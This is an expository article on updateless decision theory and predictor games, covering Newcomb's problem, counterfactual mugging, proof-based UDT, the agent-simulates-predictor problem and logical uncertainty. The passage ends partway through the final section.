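# Predictor games, updateless decision theory and the value of a predictor's knowledge

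## Updateless decision theory and games with predictors

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose, given what it believes and wants. In the usual approach, the agent first updates its probabilities on what it has observed. It then picks the action with the highest expected utility, which is the average of the possible payoffs weighted by their updated probabilities. Updateless decision theory (UDT), which the computer engineer Wei Dai (2009) set out in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, a post on the forum LessWrong, leaves out the updating step. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every observation the agent might make, and an agent that follows UDT acts on the policy that looked best before it observed anything.

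The two methods usually lead to the same action, but they differ in predictor games. These are decision problems or games in which at least one party is a predictor, meaning that its move depends on a forecast of someone else's. Philosophers have argued about such problems since the 1960s. Much of the case for UDT rests on them, as do some of the most awkward objections to it.

### Newcomb's problem

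The philosopher Robert Nozick published the best-known predictor game in 1969. An agent faces a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box (one-boxing) or both boxes (two-boxing). A predictor has already forecast the choice and put the $1,000,000 in the opaque box only if it forecast one-boxing.

Causal decision theory (CDT) ranks actions by what they cause. The opaque box is already full or empty when the agent chooses, and either way taking both boxes yields $1,000 more, so a follower of CDT two-boxes. Evidential decision theory (EDT) ranks actions by the payoff the agent should expect on learning that it had taken them. Someone who one-boxes can expect $1,000,000 and someone who two-boxes only $1,000, so a follower of EDT one-boxes.

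The two theories can disagree even when the predictor is imperfect. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) gives an example in which the predictor is right 75% of the time. One-boxing then has an expected payoff of $750,000, against $251,000 for two-boxing. If the predictor is equally accurate whichever way the agent chooses, one-boxing has the higher expected payoff whenever that accuracy exceeds 50.05%.

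A defender of two-boxing can accept this arithmetic and deny that it settles the dispute. On this view, the predictor has put more money in the boxes of people with an irrational disposition, and the two-boxer makes the best of boxes that hold less. The disagreement is partly about whether a decision theory should identify the best act given what is now in the boxes, or what the agent would have wanted to commit to before the game began. The second approach takes the *ex ante* view (Latin for "from before"), and UDT builds a complete theory of choice on it.

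### Counterfactual mugging

EDT also recommends one-boxing, so Newcomb's problem alone gives no reason to stop updating. *Counterfactual Mugging* (Nesov, 2009) describes a case that does give a reason. Omega, the usual name in this literature for an honest and extremely accurate predictor, tosses a fair coin. On tails, it asks the agent for $100. On heads, it pays the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have handed over the $100 on tails. The agent first learns of this arrangement when Omega appears, says that the coin landed tails, and asks for the money.

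Before the toss, a policy of paying has an expected value of

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\times(-\$100)+\tfrac{1}{2}\times\$10{,}000=\$4{,}950,$$

while a policy of refusing is worth nothing. After the toss, an agent who updates gives heads a probability of zero. The $10,000 drops out of the sum, and what remains is a choice between losing $100 and losing nothing.

Nesov rules out the obvious reasons to pay. The agent did not know about the game, so it could not have signed a contract beforehand that punished refusal. It will never meet Omega again, so it has no reputation to protect. A UDT agent still pays. Followers of CDT and EDT refuse, as LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* points out, although both would have seen the value of agreeing if someone had asked them before the toss. Economists call it dynamic inconsistency when an agent approves of a plan in advance but abandons it when the time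 comes to carry it out.

Many people find that answer absurd, and Nesov ends by asking whether giving up $100 for a purely counterfactual benefit counts as winning. In the comments under his post, Caspian raises a more technical worry by imagining a second being, No-mega, which pays $10,000 to anyone who would have *refused* Omega. If the agent meets No-mega with probability $q$ and Omega with probability $1-q$, paying Omega is worth $\$4{,}950\,(1-q)$ and refusing is worth $\$10{,}000\,q$, so paying is the better policy only while $q$ stays below about 0.33. Other commenters answer that a sensible prior (the probabilities an agent holds before it observes anything) also contains a mirror image of No-mega, which pays exactly those who pay Omega, and that the two roughly cancel. That seems right for the case as Nesov states it, but UDT still depends on the prior. An agent that updates can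 recover from a poor prior as evidence comes in, whereas an updateless agent keeps weighing its policies by the old probabilities, including those of games it now knows it is not playing.

### Choosing a policy

The name for this way of deciding is policy selection. Write $\Pi$ for the set of available policies, $h$ for a complete history of the world and $u(h)$ for its utility. Let $M(\pi,h)$ be the probability, before any observation, that $h$ comes about if the agent follows policy $\pi$. In a slightly altered version of the notation that McAllister (2011) uses in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, the agent computes

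$$\pi^{*}=\arg\max_{\pi\in\Pi}\;\sum_{h}M(\pi,h)\,u(h)$$

and then, on making the observation $x$, takes the action $\pi^{*}(x)$. The observation does not occur anywhere in the sum. It serves only to look up an entry in a policy that the agent has already chosen.

Updateless decision theory differs from EDT, although both lead to one-boxing. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) give a case where the two recommend different actions. An agent that trades on the stock market thinks there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher, who can predict the agent perfectly, finds out whether there is a scandal. She writes to the agent to ask for $100 million if and only if either there is no scandal and she predicts that the agent will pay, or there is a scandal and she predicts that it will refuse. She explains all this in the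 letter.

A follower of EDT pays on reading the letter, because given that it pays, there is no scandal and it loses $100 million, while given that it refuses, there is a scandal and it loses $150 million. But paying is the worse policy when the two are compared before any letter arrives. An agent disposed to pay loses $100 million in the 99.6% of cases without a scandal and $150 million in the rest, an average of $100.2 million. An agent disposed to refuse loses $150 million in the 0.4% of cases with a scandal and nothing otherwise, an average of $0.6 million. Paying does not prevent scandals, and being disposed to pay only makes the agent receive more letters.

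| Problem | CDT | EDT | UDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | two-box | one-box | one-box |
| Counterfactual mugging | refuse | refuse | pay |
| The researcher's letter | refuse | pay | refuse |

An updateless agent can still respond to evidence. In one of Dai's examples, an urn holds five red and five white balls, and before each draw the agent has to state the probability that the next ball is red. The score rewards accurate probabilities. The best policy, chosen before the first draw, is to state the share of red among the balls still in the urn, which is one half at the start and four ninths after one red ball has come out. Ordinary updating gives the same probabilities. A policy can make the action depend on the observation in as much detail as one likes, so an agent that selects policies can always imitate one that updates, as Soares and Fallenstein note, but the reverse does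 not hold. Policy selection therefore never does worse when judged from the *ex ante* standpoint, though this will not persuade someone who rejects that standpoint.

### What the agent controls

An agent that selects a policy still needs to know what would be different if it followed another one. Suppose Newcomb's predictor bases its forecast on the agent's DNA at birth. Cooper and colleagues observe that a causal reasoner who plans at any time after birth will plan to two-box, because no plan can affect what the predictor has already read. Comparing whole policies does not help the agent if it treats the forecast as fixed.

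UDT therefore also has the agent regard itself as choosing the output of its decision algorithm, and the choice takes effect wherever that algorithm is run or correctly predicted. Soares and Fallenstein illustrate this with a Prisoner's Dilemma between two identical deterministic programs. If both cooperate, each gets 2. If both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. A causal reasoner assigns some probability $p$ to the other program cooperating, calculates $2p$ for cooperating and $2p+1$ for defecting, and defects whatever $p$ is. But two of the four outcomes in that calculation are impossible, because identical programs given the same input return the same output. The agent gets 2 if the algorithm returns "cooperate" and 1 if it returns "defect", so a UDT agent cooperates even if it cares only about its own payoff.

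*Towards a New Decision Theory* models this with programs. The agent has source code $S$, receives an input $X$ and must return an output $Y$. The world is a program that calls $S$ at one or more points. Choosing $Y$ settles what $S$ returns on input $X$ at all of those points, and what any logically equivalent program returns. Counterfactual mugging becomes a program with two branches. On one branch, Omega asks for $100 and the program calls $S$. On the other, the program calls Omega's prediction routine, which works out what $S$ would have returned. If choosing "give $100" makes the routine sufficiently more likely to return the same output, the gain on the second branch outweighs the loss on the first.

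Dai's original version, now called UDT 1.0, chooses the single best output for the input it has received. In 2010 he found a case in which this fails. Omega copies an agent and gives one copy the number 1 and the other the number 2. Each copy must pick option A or B without talking to the other, and each gets $10 if they pick different options and nothing otherwise.

Suppose the copy that sees "1" considers picking A. If this implies that the other copy also picks A, then by symmetry picking B implies that the other copy picks B, and either choice earns nothing. If picking A instead implies that the other copy picks B, then A and B look equally good. The copy might as well pick A, but by the same reasoning the other copy picks A too, so they don't get the $10 under either assumption.

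UDT 1.1 ranks complete mappings from inputs to outputs before considering its own input. Two of the four mappings here earn the money, "A on 1, B on 2" and "B on 1, A on 2". Both copies go through the mappings in the same order and choose the same winning one, and then each looks up the output for its own number. In McAllister's formal statement, only the probabilities change. UDT 1.1 replaces UDT 1.0's function $M(X,Y,h)$ of one input and one output with a function $M(\pi,h)$ of a policy, so the formula given earlier is UDT 1.1.

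The repair works because the copies share their code and goals. In most predictor games between rivals, the players have different code and different goals. Dai doubted that anything similar would work for such players, and suspected that the general problem might have no solution.

### Proof-based UDT

In both versions $M$ is a placeholder. Dai calls it a "mathematical intuition" and leaves open how it should work. Proof-based UDT fills the gap, at least for worlds without chance, by replacing intuition with formal proof. It uses Peano Arithmetic, a standard system of axioms for the whole numbers, in which one can also state and prove facts about what programs do. The version in Soares and Fallenstein runs as follows:

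1. List the possible outcomes from best to worst, and the available policies in some fixed order.
2. Start with the best outcome. For each policy in turn, check whether Peano Arithmetic proves the statement "if the agent chooses this policy, the world yields this outcome".
3. Return the first policy for which there is such a proof.
4. If there is none, move down to the next outcome and repeat. If the outcomes run out, return the first policy on the list.

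Newcomb's problem is a convenient test. Slepnev (2011), in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, writes it as a few lines of code that call the agent's function twice, once to determine whether the opaque box contains $1,000,000 and once to determine which boxes the agent takes. The agent observes nothing relevant before it chooses, so its only policies are "one-box" and "two-box". The conceivable outcomes, from highest to lowest, are $1,001,000, $1,000,000, $1,000 and $0.

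The search begins with $1,001,000. One-boxing does not lead there, because the code then returns $1,000,000. Two-boxing does not either, because both calls go to the same function and return the same answer, so the opaque box is empty if the agent takes both. The search moves down to $1,000,000 and tries one-boxing. If both calls return "one-box", the code fills the opaque box and gives it to the agent, which takes only a few lines to prove. The algorithm then stops and returns "one-box". Nobody had to tell it which part of the code was the predictor. Soares and Fallenstein count this as a main attraction of the approach, since searching for proofs is enough to find every place where the agent's choice matters.

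The algorithm defines the best choice, but a computer could not run it. Checking that no proof exists would take a halting oracle, an imaginary device that can tell whether any given program ever stops. The algorithm can also give the wrong answer, because in ordinary logic a false assumption implies everything. Suppose an agent's code returns "Low" in a world where High, Med and Low have payoffs of 3, 2 and 1. Peano Arithmetic proves that this agent never chooses Med, and hence also proves "if the agent chooses Med, the payoff is 3". If the policies come up in the wrong order, proof-based UDT wrongly names Med as the best policy for this agent.

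This problem does not arise when the agent being analysed is the proof-based UDT algorithm itself. Suppose the algorithm returned a policy only because Peano Arithmetic proved that it would never choose that policy. Then it would have chosen the policy, and Peano Arithmetic would have proved a falsehood. This cannot happen if Peano Arithmetic proves only truths, so the problem does not affect the run through Newcomb's problem above. Slepnev's version also has an explicit safeguard. If the agent finds a proof that it will not take some action, it immediately takes that action.

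The algorithm cannot handle chance, because it looks for guaranteed outcomes rather than expected ones. It also finds a good policy only if the relevant proof exists. Soares and Fallenstein warn that this proof may not exist when the world contains other agents that also search for proofs about what UDT will do.

### Simulation and general reasoning

Those other agents might predict in either of two ways. One is to simulate the other party by running its decision procedure, or tracing it in full, and reading off the result. This generally takes at least as much computing as the procedure itself. Two agents cannot both predict each other's moves this way, because each simulation would have to contain a simulation of the other, without end.

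The alternative is to reason from general facts about the procedure. Neither program in the Prisoner's Dilemma has to run the other, because the fact that they are identical is enough. Proof-based UDT is an even clearer example, since no machine can run it, yet a few paragraphs of argument were enough to establish that it one-boxes. Any predictor able to follow that argument could safely put the million in the box.

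A party with little computing power can sometimes predict a party with a lot of it. A large epistemic advantage, which means being able to work out more about the other side's move than it can work out about yours, may be worth less than one would think. Soares and Fallenstein mention a game over ten dollars between a human and a UDT agent. The agent can simulate the human and she cannot simulate it, but she gets nine of the ten dollars.

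### The agent as the simulation

When a predictor does work by simulation, the followers of CDT have a reply that needs none of this machinery. The agent in front of the boxes cannot tell whether it is the real agent or the copy that the predictor is running. If it is the copy, its choice *causes* the opaque box to be full or empty. Cooper and colleagues give the sum for an agent that thinks the two equally likely: one-boxing gains $1,000,000 if the agent is the copy and loses $1,000 if it is not, for an expected advantage of

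$$0.5\times\$1{,}000{,}000-0.5\times\$1{,}000=\$499{,}500.$$

The agent does not need to take the idea very seriously, either. With these payoffs a probability of about one in a thousand of being the copy is enough to make one-boxing the better act. (The copy does have to care about what the real agent earns.)

The same approach works for the predictor with 75% accuracy. Suppose it flips a coin. On heads it decides at random whether to fill the box, and on tails it simulates the agent and acts on the result. The probability that the agent is the copy depends on which side one takes in a long-running dispute about probability. One side gives heads and tails equal probability, then splits the tails half equally between the real agent and the copy, so the probability of being the copy is one quarter. The other side gives equal probability to the three possible positions (real on heads, real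 on tails, copy on tails), which makes it one third. One-boxing is better by a wide margin here with either figure. Cooper and colleagues adopt a generalised form of the second rule, because earlier work had shown that the best *ex ante* policy is always among those that CDT permits when an agent forms its beliefs that way.

Some predictors do not run copies of the agent, and one that reads DNA does not seem to contain anything that the agent could be. Cooper and colleagues suggest that the agent might identify with the prediction anyway, because the prediction will match its own behaviour exactly. This stretches the meaning of "identify". They also find that if the prediction jumps as the agent's probability of choosing an action varies, then in some cases no reasonable view about which copy one is makes CDT agree with the best policy.

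The argument also differs from UDT about what the agent controls. In the simulation story, the agent determines either the forecast or the real choice without knowing which, whereas under UDT it determines both, because both are outputs of one algorithm. For many problems the difference has no practical effect. AlephNeil (2010), in *What is Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory?*, argues from the UDT side that replacing a predictor's move with a second move by the agent, made with the same information, gives an equivalent game.

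AlephNeil adds that UDT is a theory for one decision-maker, which treats all other parties as robots whose behaviour the agent works out from their code. This causes no trouble as long as only the predictor does the predicting and the agent takes its accuracy as given, as in all the problems so far. But suppose the agent can compute the predictor's move before it chooses. It then knows what is in the opaque box without looking inside. If it treats the predictor's move as another fixed fact, it has every reason to take both boxes, and a predictor who foresees this will leave the opaque one empty. Under policy selection, the agent sets aside what it has observed, but it is less clear whether it should also set aside what it has calculated. The later proposals called UDT 2 and logical updatelessness are attempts to deal with this problem.

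## Newcomb's problem when the agent can simulate the predictor

### A Prisoner's Dilemma with a faster second player

Wei Dai came across the problem with calculated knowledge in 2009, in a LessWrong discussion of how logic alone could connect two agents' choices. His example is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which the second player sees the first player's move before choosing. The payoffs are the same as in the earlier game between identical programs, but these players only think in similar ways, so each one's choice is evidence about the other's but does not determine it.

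If the second player updates on seeing the first player's move, its own choice is no longer evidence about that move. Defecting earns one point more whatever the first player did (3 instead of 2, or 1 instead of 0), so the second player defects. A UDT player in the same position does not update on the observation, so it still treats the two choices as connected and has a reason to cooperate.

Dai then gives the second player enough computing power to simulate the first. The second player computes the first player's move, so it has no uncertainty about it. Without uncertainty there is no correlation, so the second player's own choice again gives it no information about that move, and it defects. The first player expects this and defects too. Each gets 1, but would have got 2 if both had cooperated.

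This result is strange because the second player was going to see the first move anyway. UDT stops that observation from doing any harm, but it has no similar rule for calculations, and the simulation reveals the same fact by calculation.

Dai traced the problem to the "mathematical intuition" in his theory, the part that estimates what would follow from each possible output. If that part is designed to be as accurate as possible, it will run a full simulation whenever it can. The agent might do better with a less accurate intuition, but the theory only optimises the agent's output and takes how the intuition works as given.

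One participant asked how the first player could foresee the defection when it has too little computing power to simulate the second. General reasoning is enough, because the first player only has to work out that an opponent able to simulate it will stop seeing any connection between their choices. Another participant pointed out that the first player's move might depend on the second player's, in which case the simulation would not return a plain answer. Dai replied that the second player can keep simulating until the first runs out of computing time and has to output something.

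In Dai's formulation, the second player provokes mutual defection even if it can see where the simulation leads, because the decision to simulate happens inside the intuition and the player does not control that decision. Dai did not think that simulation was always a mistake. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, a player who can compute the opponent's next throw should do so.

### Agent Simulates Predictor

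In April 2010 Gary Drescher, a computer scientist who has written on Newcomb's problem, reduced this kind of case to a version of that problem. Slepnev (2011) published it with his permission in *Example decision theory problem: "Agent simulates predictor"*. In the comments, Drescher says he distilled it from Prisoner's Dilemma scenarios, which he credits to Dai and others.

The boxes and payoffs are the usual ones. The predictor reasons correctly, but it has far less computing power than the agent. It cannot simulate the agent, and relies on a general understanding of how the agent makes decisions. The agent follows UDT and has enough computing power to simulate the predictor in full. The game then goes as follows:

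1. The agent simulates the predictor and finds out what it forecasts.
2. The forecast is now a mathematical fact for the agent, with probability 1, and it keeps that probability whichever action the agent considers. In Drescher's words, the agent "does not regard the prediction outcome as contingent on the agent's computation".
3. Two-boxing pays $1,000 more whether the opaque box is full or empty, so the agent two-boxes in either case.
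4. The predictor can follow steps 1 to 3 without running any simulation, because they do not depend on what the forecast turns out to be. It forecasts two-boxing and leaves the opaque box empty.
5. The agent's simulation shows, correctly, that the box is empty. The agent takes both boxes and leaves with $1,000.

An agent too slow to simulate the predictor could have one-boxed and received $1,000,000, provided the predictor could tell that it would one-box. The payoff depends on how the agent reaches its choice as well as on the choice itself, which prompted the LessWrong question *Is agent simulates predictor a fair problem*.

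This does not happen when the predictor runs the agent's own program, as in *What a reduction of "could" could look like*, another LessWrong post, because the agent then has no separate forecast to look up. Drescher's predictor is a different and much smaller program, and the agent can work out the predictor's result without first making its own choice.

The problem is consistent, although some readers thought it contradicted itself. One of them objected that the predictor foresees the agent's choice, yet the agent is supposed to believe that the forecast would be the same whatever it chose. The forecast is correct and depends on how the agent decides. The trouble is in how the agent compares its options. After proving that the box is empty, it still assumes this when it considers what would happen if it one-boxed, even though a predictor this good would have filled the box for an agent that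 was going to one-box.

Another reader argued that a simulation should make the agent *more* inclined to one-box, since the agent can now see how accurate the predictor is. This argument would work for an agent that let the forecast vary with its choice. Drescher's agent has already calculated the forecast and treats it as fixed, so it doesn't use the predictor's accuracy.

If the result of the simulation instead counts as an observation, the problem resembles Newcomb's problem with a transparent second box. A policy can then make the agent's choice depend on the forecast, so there are four policies. Let $x$ be the probability that the predictor forecasts one-boxing for an agent that always matches the forecast, and let $y$ be the same probability for an agent that always does the opposite.

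| Policy | Expected payoff |
|---|---|
| One-box whatever the forecast | $1,000,000 |
| Two-box whatever the forecast | $1,000 |
| Do what the predictor forecast | $1,000,000x + $1,000(1 − x) |
| Do the opposite of the forecast | $1,001,000y |

Always one-boxing, regardless of the forecast, does at least as well as the other three policies unless $y$ is greater than 1000/1001. That would require a predictor that nearly always fills the box for an agent that does the opposite of the forecast. An agent that compared these policies before running the simulation would therefore one-box even if the simulation showed an empty box, which never happens if the predictor can foresee this.

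### The problem as a search for proofs

Slepnev restates the problem with proofs in place of simulation, which makes it easier to see how such a weak predictor can predict the agent with such certainty. The agent goes through all proofs up to length $M$ and takes the action for which it has proved the highest payoff. The predictor can only go through proofs up to a much smaller length $N$, but it has the extra axiom that the agent's proof system is consistent (never proves a contradiction).

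The predictor reasons that the agent has time to trace the predictor's whole calculation, and so will prove that the opaque box contains some amount $X$. The agent will also prove that one-boxing pays $X$ and two-boxing pays $X+\$1{,}000$. It could then one-box only if it had also proved some higher payoff for one-boxing. Together, the two different payoffs for one-boxing would prove that the agent does not one-box. But the agent's proof system could also prove that it does, by retracing the agent's steps, so the system would contain a contradiction. The extra axiom rules that out, so the predictor concludes that the agent two-boxes. The argument is short because the predictor never has to find the value of $X$.

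One reader asked what would happen if the agent proved that relying on any proof longer than $N$ would leave it with only $1,000. The agent may well be able to prove this, but it cannot act on the result. It would have to find the proof about the opaque box and then ignore it, and its decision rule gives it no way to ignore a proof.

### Strong axioms against long calculations

In Slepnev's version, the agent has more time and the predictor has an extra axiom. In 2015 the mathematician Patrick LaVictoire worked out what happens when they swap these advantages.

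He uses two systems of axioms, Peano Arithmetic and ZFC. Peano Arithmetic is the system for whole numbers in which proof-based UDT searches for proofs. ZFC, or Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory with the axiom of choice, is enough for nearly all of ordinary mathematics. It is stronger than Peano Arithmetic and proves that Peano Arithmetic is sound, meaning that everything Peano Arithmetic proves about whole numbers is true. Peano Arithmetic cannot prove its own soundness, let alone that of ZFC.

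Write $A=1$ if the agent one-boxes and $A=2$ if it two-boxes, and write $\Box_{PA}(\ldots)$ for "Peano Arithmetic proves that ...". Both of LaVictoire's cases rest on one lemma. Suppose that a program always returns 1 or 2, and that ZFC has a short proof, of length about $\log N$, that the program finishes within $N$ steps. Then ZFC also has a proof of length about $\log N$ that

$$A=1\;\leftrightarrow\;\Box_{PA}(A=1).$$

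In words, the program returns 1 exactly when Peano Arithmetic proves that it does.

If Peano Arithmetic proves that the program returns 1, then the program does return 1, because ZFC proves that Peano Arithmetic is sound. Conversely, if the program returns 1, it does so after at most $N$ steps, so listing every step of the run gives a proof in Peano Arithmetic.

Writing out the run may take an enormous proof in Peano Arithmetic. The ZFC proof stays short because it only has to establish that such a proof exists. It has to mention the number $N$, which takes about $\log N$ digits (seven for a million), but it doesn't have to go through $N$ steps. A reader pointed out that LaVictoire had underestimated the length of the Peano Arithmetic proof, since each line has to describe the contents of the program's memory. This doesn't affect either case, because in both the party searching for proofs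 in Peano Arithmetic has no limit on their length.

A party with strong axioms can therefore find out in a few lines how the other party's long calculation relates to its result. Which party has the strong axioms differs between the cases.

| | Agent searches | Predictor searches | Agent's choice | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent trusts predictor | ZFC, up to length N | all of Peano Arithmetic | one-box | $1,000,000 |
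| Agent simulates predictor | all of Peano Arithmetic | ZFC, up to length N | two-box | $1,000 |

In both cases the agent works down the list of payoffs from $1,001,000, much like the proof-based UDT that Soares and Fallenstein define. It two-boxes if it never finds a suitable proof. The predictor looks for a proof that the agent one-boxes or a proof that it two-boxes, and stops at the first one it finds. It fills the box if that proof shows that the agent one-boxes, and leaves the box empty if the proof shows that the agent two-boxes or if it finds no proof.

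### When the agent trusts the predictor

In LaVictoire's first case, the agent searches ZFC proofs up to length $N$ and the predictor searches all of Peano Arithmetic. The predictor's search is far too long for the agent to retrace, but the agent can apply the lemma to itself.

1. The agent's own search has a limit, so the agent always finishes. By the lemma, ZFC has a short proof that the agent one-boxes exactly when Peano Arithmetic proves that it does. If $N$ is large enough, this proof is within the agent's reach.
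2. The agent looks for a way to get $1,001,000. If it found a proof that two-boxing pays this much, it would two-box. The predictor would foresee that and leave the opaque box empty, so the payoff would be $1,000 and ZFC would have proved something false. ZFC could also prove the true payoff, which would make it inconsistent. Assuming that ZFC is consistent, the agent finds no such proof. It also finds no proof that one-boxing pays $1,001,000, since one-boxing never pays more than $1,000,000.
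3. The agent moves down to $1,000,000. The same argument rules out a proof that two-boxing pays this amount. For one-boxing there is a real proof. If the agent one-boxes, Peano Arithmetic proves that it does, and the predictor finds the proof and fills the box.
4. The agent one-boxes. Peano Arithmetic can retrace its finite run, so the predictor finds a proof of one-boxing and the box is full.

The agent needs its stronger axioms in the third step. The predictor stops at the first proof it finds, so the agent must be sure that Peano Arithmetic contains no false proof of two-boxing for the predictor to find first. The agent can rule this out because ZFC proves that Peano Arithmetic is sound. It needs to know only that the forecast will match its choice, and it learns this without calculating the forecast.

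### When the agent simulates the predictor

LaVictoire then swaps the two systems. The predictor now searches ZFC proofs up to length $N$, and the agent searches all of Peano Arithmetic. The lemma now applies to the predictor, because its search is the bounded one. Peano Arithmetic can retrace that search and prove what the predictor forecasts, whatever the forecast is. The predictor can give a short ZFC proof of this and then consider each of its two possible forecasts.

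Suppose first that the predictor forecasts one-boxing and fills the box. Peano Arithmetic then proves that the box is full and hence that two-boxing pays $1,001,000, but it does not prove that one-boxing pays that much. Since $1,001,000 is the highest payoff on the agent's list, the agent stops searching and two-boxes.

Now suppose the predictor forecasts two-boxing and leaves the box empty. Peano Arithmetic proves that the box is empty, so it also proves that two-boxing pays $1,000. The agent would do something else only if it first found a proof of a higher payoff. But it would act on such a proof at once and receive at most $1,000, so Peano Arithmetic would have proved something false. ZFC proves that this cannot happen, so the agent two-boxes here too.

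Both suppositions lead to two-boxing, and the whole argument can be written as a short proof in ZFC. The predictor finds this proof within its limit, predicts that the agent will two-box and leaves the box empty, so the agent gets $1,000.

The swap changes both parties' axioms and computing time, but the agent loses the million because of the change in computing time. If the agent in the failing case searched all of ZFC instead of all of Peano Arithmetic, it could still retrace the predictor's search and prove whether the box is full. Two-boxing would still come out $1,000 ahead, so the stronger axioms would not help. The predictor's axioms matter because they allow it to prove, with little computing time, that the agent will reason this way.

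### The same result with oracles

In each case, one search stops at length $N$ and the other never stops, so the result might depend on the length limit. LaVictoire's follow-up, *Agent simulates predictor using second level oracles*, doesn't limit the length of either search. He credits the idea to Jessica Taylor.

One party now has a halting oracle for ZFC, which it can use to check whether any given statement has a ZFC proof of any length. The other party has a more powerful oracle, for PA+Π₁. This system is Peano Arithmetic plus every true statement of the form "every whole number $n$ has property $\phi$", where a finite calculation can check the property for any single $n$. One such statement is that Peano Arithmetic is consistent, since this means that no number encodes a proof of a contradiction in it. With these axioms, PA+Π₁ can settle whether any given program halts.

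The lemma carries over to PA+Π₁. If $\phi$ combines statements of this form using "and", "or" and "not", then ZFC proves that $\phi$ is true if and only if PA+Π₁ proves $\phi$. As before, one direction holds because ZFC proves that PA+Π₁ is sound. The other holds because PA+Π₁ proves every true component of the form "every $n$ has the property" and disproves every false one. The true components are axioms of PA+Π₁, and for each false one, some number lacks the property, which PA+Π₁ can check.

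The two cases then have the same results as before. An agent with a halting oracle for ZFC one-boxes against a predictor with the more powerful oracle, and gets the million. If they swap oracles, the agent two-boxes. The agent loses money when it has enough computing power to calculate this predictor's forecast. Great computing power is not harmful in itself, since the agent that gets the million can also settle questions that no real computer could.

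### Whether two-boxing is a mistake

One response to LaVictoire's failing case is that the agent does nothing wrong. It reasons in Peano Arithmetic, which cannot prove that ZFC is consistent, so it cannot rule out a contradiction in the predictor's axioms. A contradiction would make the predictor's proofs about the agent worthless, and two-boxing is the right choice against a predictor whose forecasts are unrelated to what the agent does. The same response applies to Slepnev's version, where the agent's axioms also do not prove that the predictor's are consistent.

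The commenter who raises this point is not satisfied with it, because the agent proves that one-boxing pays $0 but does not prove that one-boxing pays $1,000,000. An agent that was merely unsure whether to trust the predictor should prove neither statement. If Peano Arithmetic could prove that the agent does not one-box, both statements would follow, because a provably false assumption implies everything. The agent proves only the first because it traces the predictor's calculation, finds the box empty, and then evaluates one-boxing as if the box would be empty whatever it chose.

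Even an agent with axioms strong enough to trust the predictor would two-box if it had time to simulate the predictor's forecast, so the weakness of the agent's axioms does not determine its choice either.

A commenter on Slepnev's post calls the predictor's extra axiom an unfair advantage, and notes that if the agent had a matching axiom about the predictor, both systems would be inconsistent. Suppose the agent's system $S$ and the predictor's system $T$ each prove the other consistent. One can then argue inside $S$ that if $S$ contained a contradiction, $T$ could check the proof of it and so prove that $S$ is inconsistent. But $T$ also proves that $S$ is consistent, so $T$ would contain a contradiction too. Since $S$ proves that $T$ is consistent, it follows that $S$ proves its own consistency. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, only an inconsistent system of this kind can do that,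 so $S$ is inconsistent. The same argument shows that $T$ is inconsistent.

### When the predictor finds no proof

The same commenter adds that a predictor with no axiom about the agent's consistency will not find a proof of what the agent does. Drescher's problem does not specify what happens in that case. Another reader therefore objects that the problem is underspecified, and expects the predictor's search to fail whenever the agent simulates it.

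Under LaVictoire's rule, the box stays empty if the predictor finds no proof about the agent's choice, and this default can matter a great deal. Consider an agent that can trace the predictor's search, and a predictor whose axioms are too weak to prove anything about the agent's choice. The agent learns whether the box is empty or full and takes both boxes either way, so it gets $1,000 if the default is empty and $1,001,000 if the default is full. With a full default, the agent's extra computing power earns it $1,000 more than one-boxing would have, but only because the predictor can't predict its choice. The default makes no difference in LaVictoire's failing case, since the predictor does find a proof.

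In a related puzzle, the limited predictor problem, the rules specify the default. The predictor runs the agent's program for $N$ steps and assumes that the agent will two-box if the program has not finished by then. An agent with a halting oracle one-boxes and gets the million if $N$ is large enough and the predictor can run the agent's code, including its oracle calls. The oracle answers instantly, so the agent's program takes few steps, and the agent can prove that the predictor will finish simulating it.

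Without an oracle, the agent has to search for proofs step by step, and it can run out of time. Suppose that $N$ is a large random number with no description shorter than its own digits. The predictor's code has to contain $N$, so it is at least about $\log N$ bits long. Any proof about the game has to quote that code, so it is at least as long. The time needed to search through all proofs grows exponentially with their length, and an exponential of $\log N$ is at least of the order of $N$. By the time the agent finds the proof that it should one-box, the predictor has given up and left the box empty.

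The agent can succeed if $N$ is huge but has a short description, such as a tower of exponents. The proof can then also be short, and the agent can find it long before the predictor's time is up. To do this, its program must account for its own running time and prove what the agent will earn if it makes a certain choice *and* stops early enough for the predictor to see it.

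## Choosing a policy before finishing the calculation

Drescher's agent does not get the million because it calculates the predictor's forecast and then treats it as fixed. UDT avoids the same problem with observations by having the agent choose a policy as if it had not made them yet. Several people have tried to extend this idea to calculations. Their main test case is counterfactual mugging with a mathematical fact in place of the coin.

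### Counterfactual mugging on a digit of pi

Nesov published this version in 2009 as *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty*. Omega works out the 10,000th decimal digit of pi. If the digit is even, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it is odd, Omega pays the agent $10,000, provided the agent would have paid the $100 if the digit had been even. The digit is 8, so Omega asks for the money.

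An agent that has not computed the digit has no reason to favour odd or even. If it fixes its policy at that point, paying is worth $4,950 on average, as it was with a real coin, and refusing is worth nothing, so the agent agrees to pay. An agent that computes the digit first finds that it is even. The $10,000 then has a probability of zero, and the agent refuses. (Omega must not have picked this digit because it was even. It could ask the agent for a random number before explaining the game, and use the digit in that position.)

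The agent's doubt about the digit is an example of logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about facts that one has not yet computed but that follow from what one already knows. *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction* (Yuan, 2016) introduces the subject with the example of the $10^{100}$th digit of pi. The definition of pi determines the digit, but that doesn't help someone who has to bet on it now.

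Slepnev (2012), in *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?*, argues for paying without relying on treating digits like coins. An AI must write a program that will face the mugging, this time on the millionth digit. The AI cannot compute the digit, but the program will be able to, and the AI keeps whatever the program wins. The only feature of the program that affects the AI's winnings is whether it pays when asked, so writing the program amounts to accepting or refusing a bet that wins $10,000 if the digit is odd and loses $100 if it is even.

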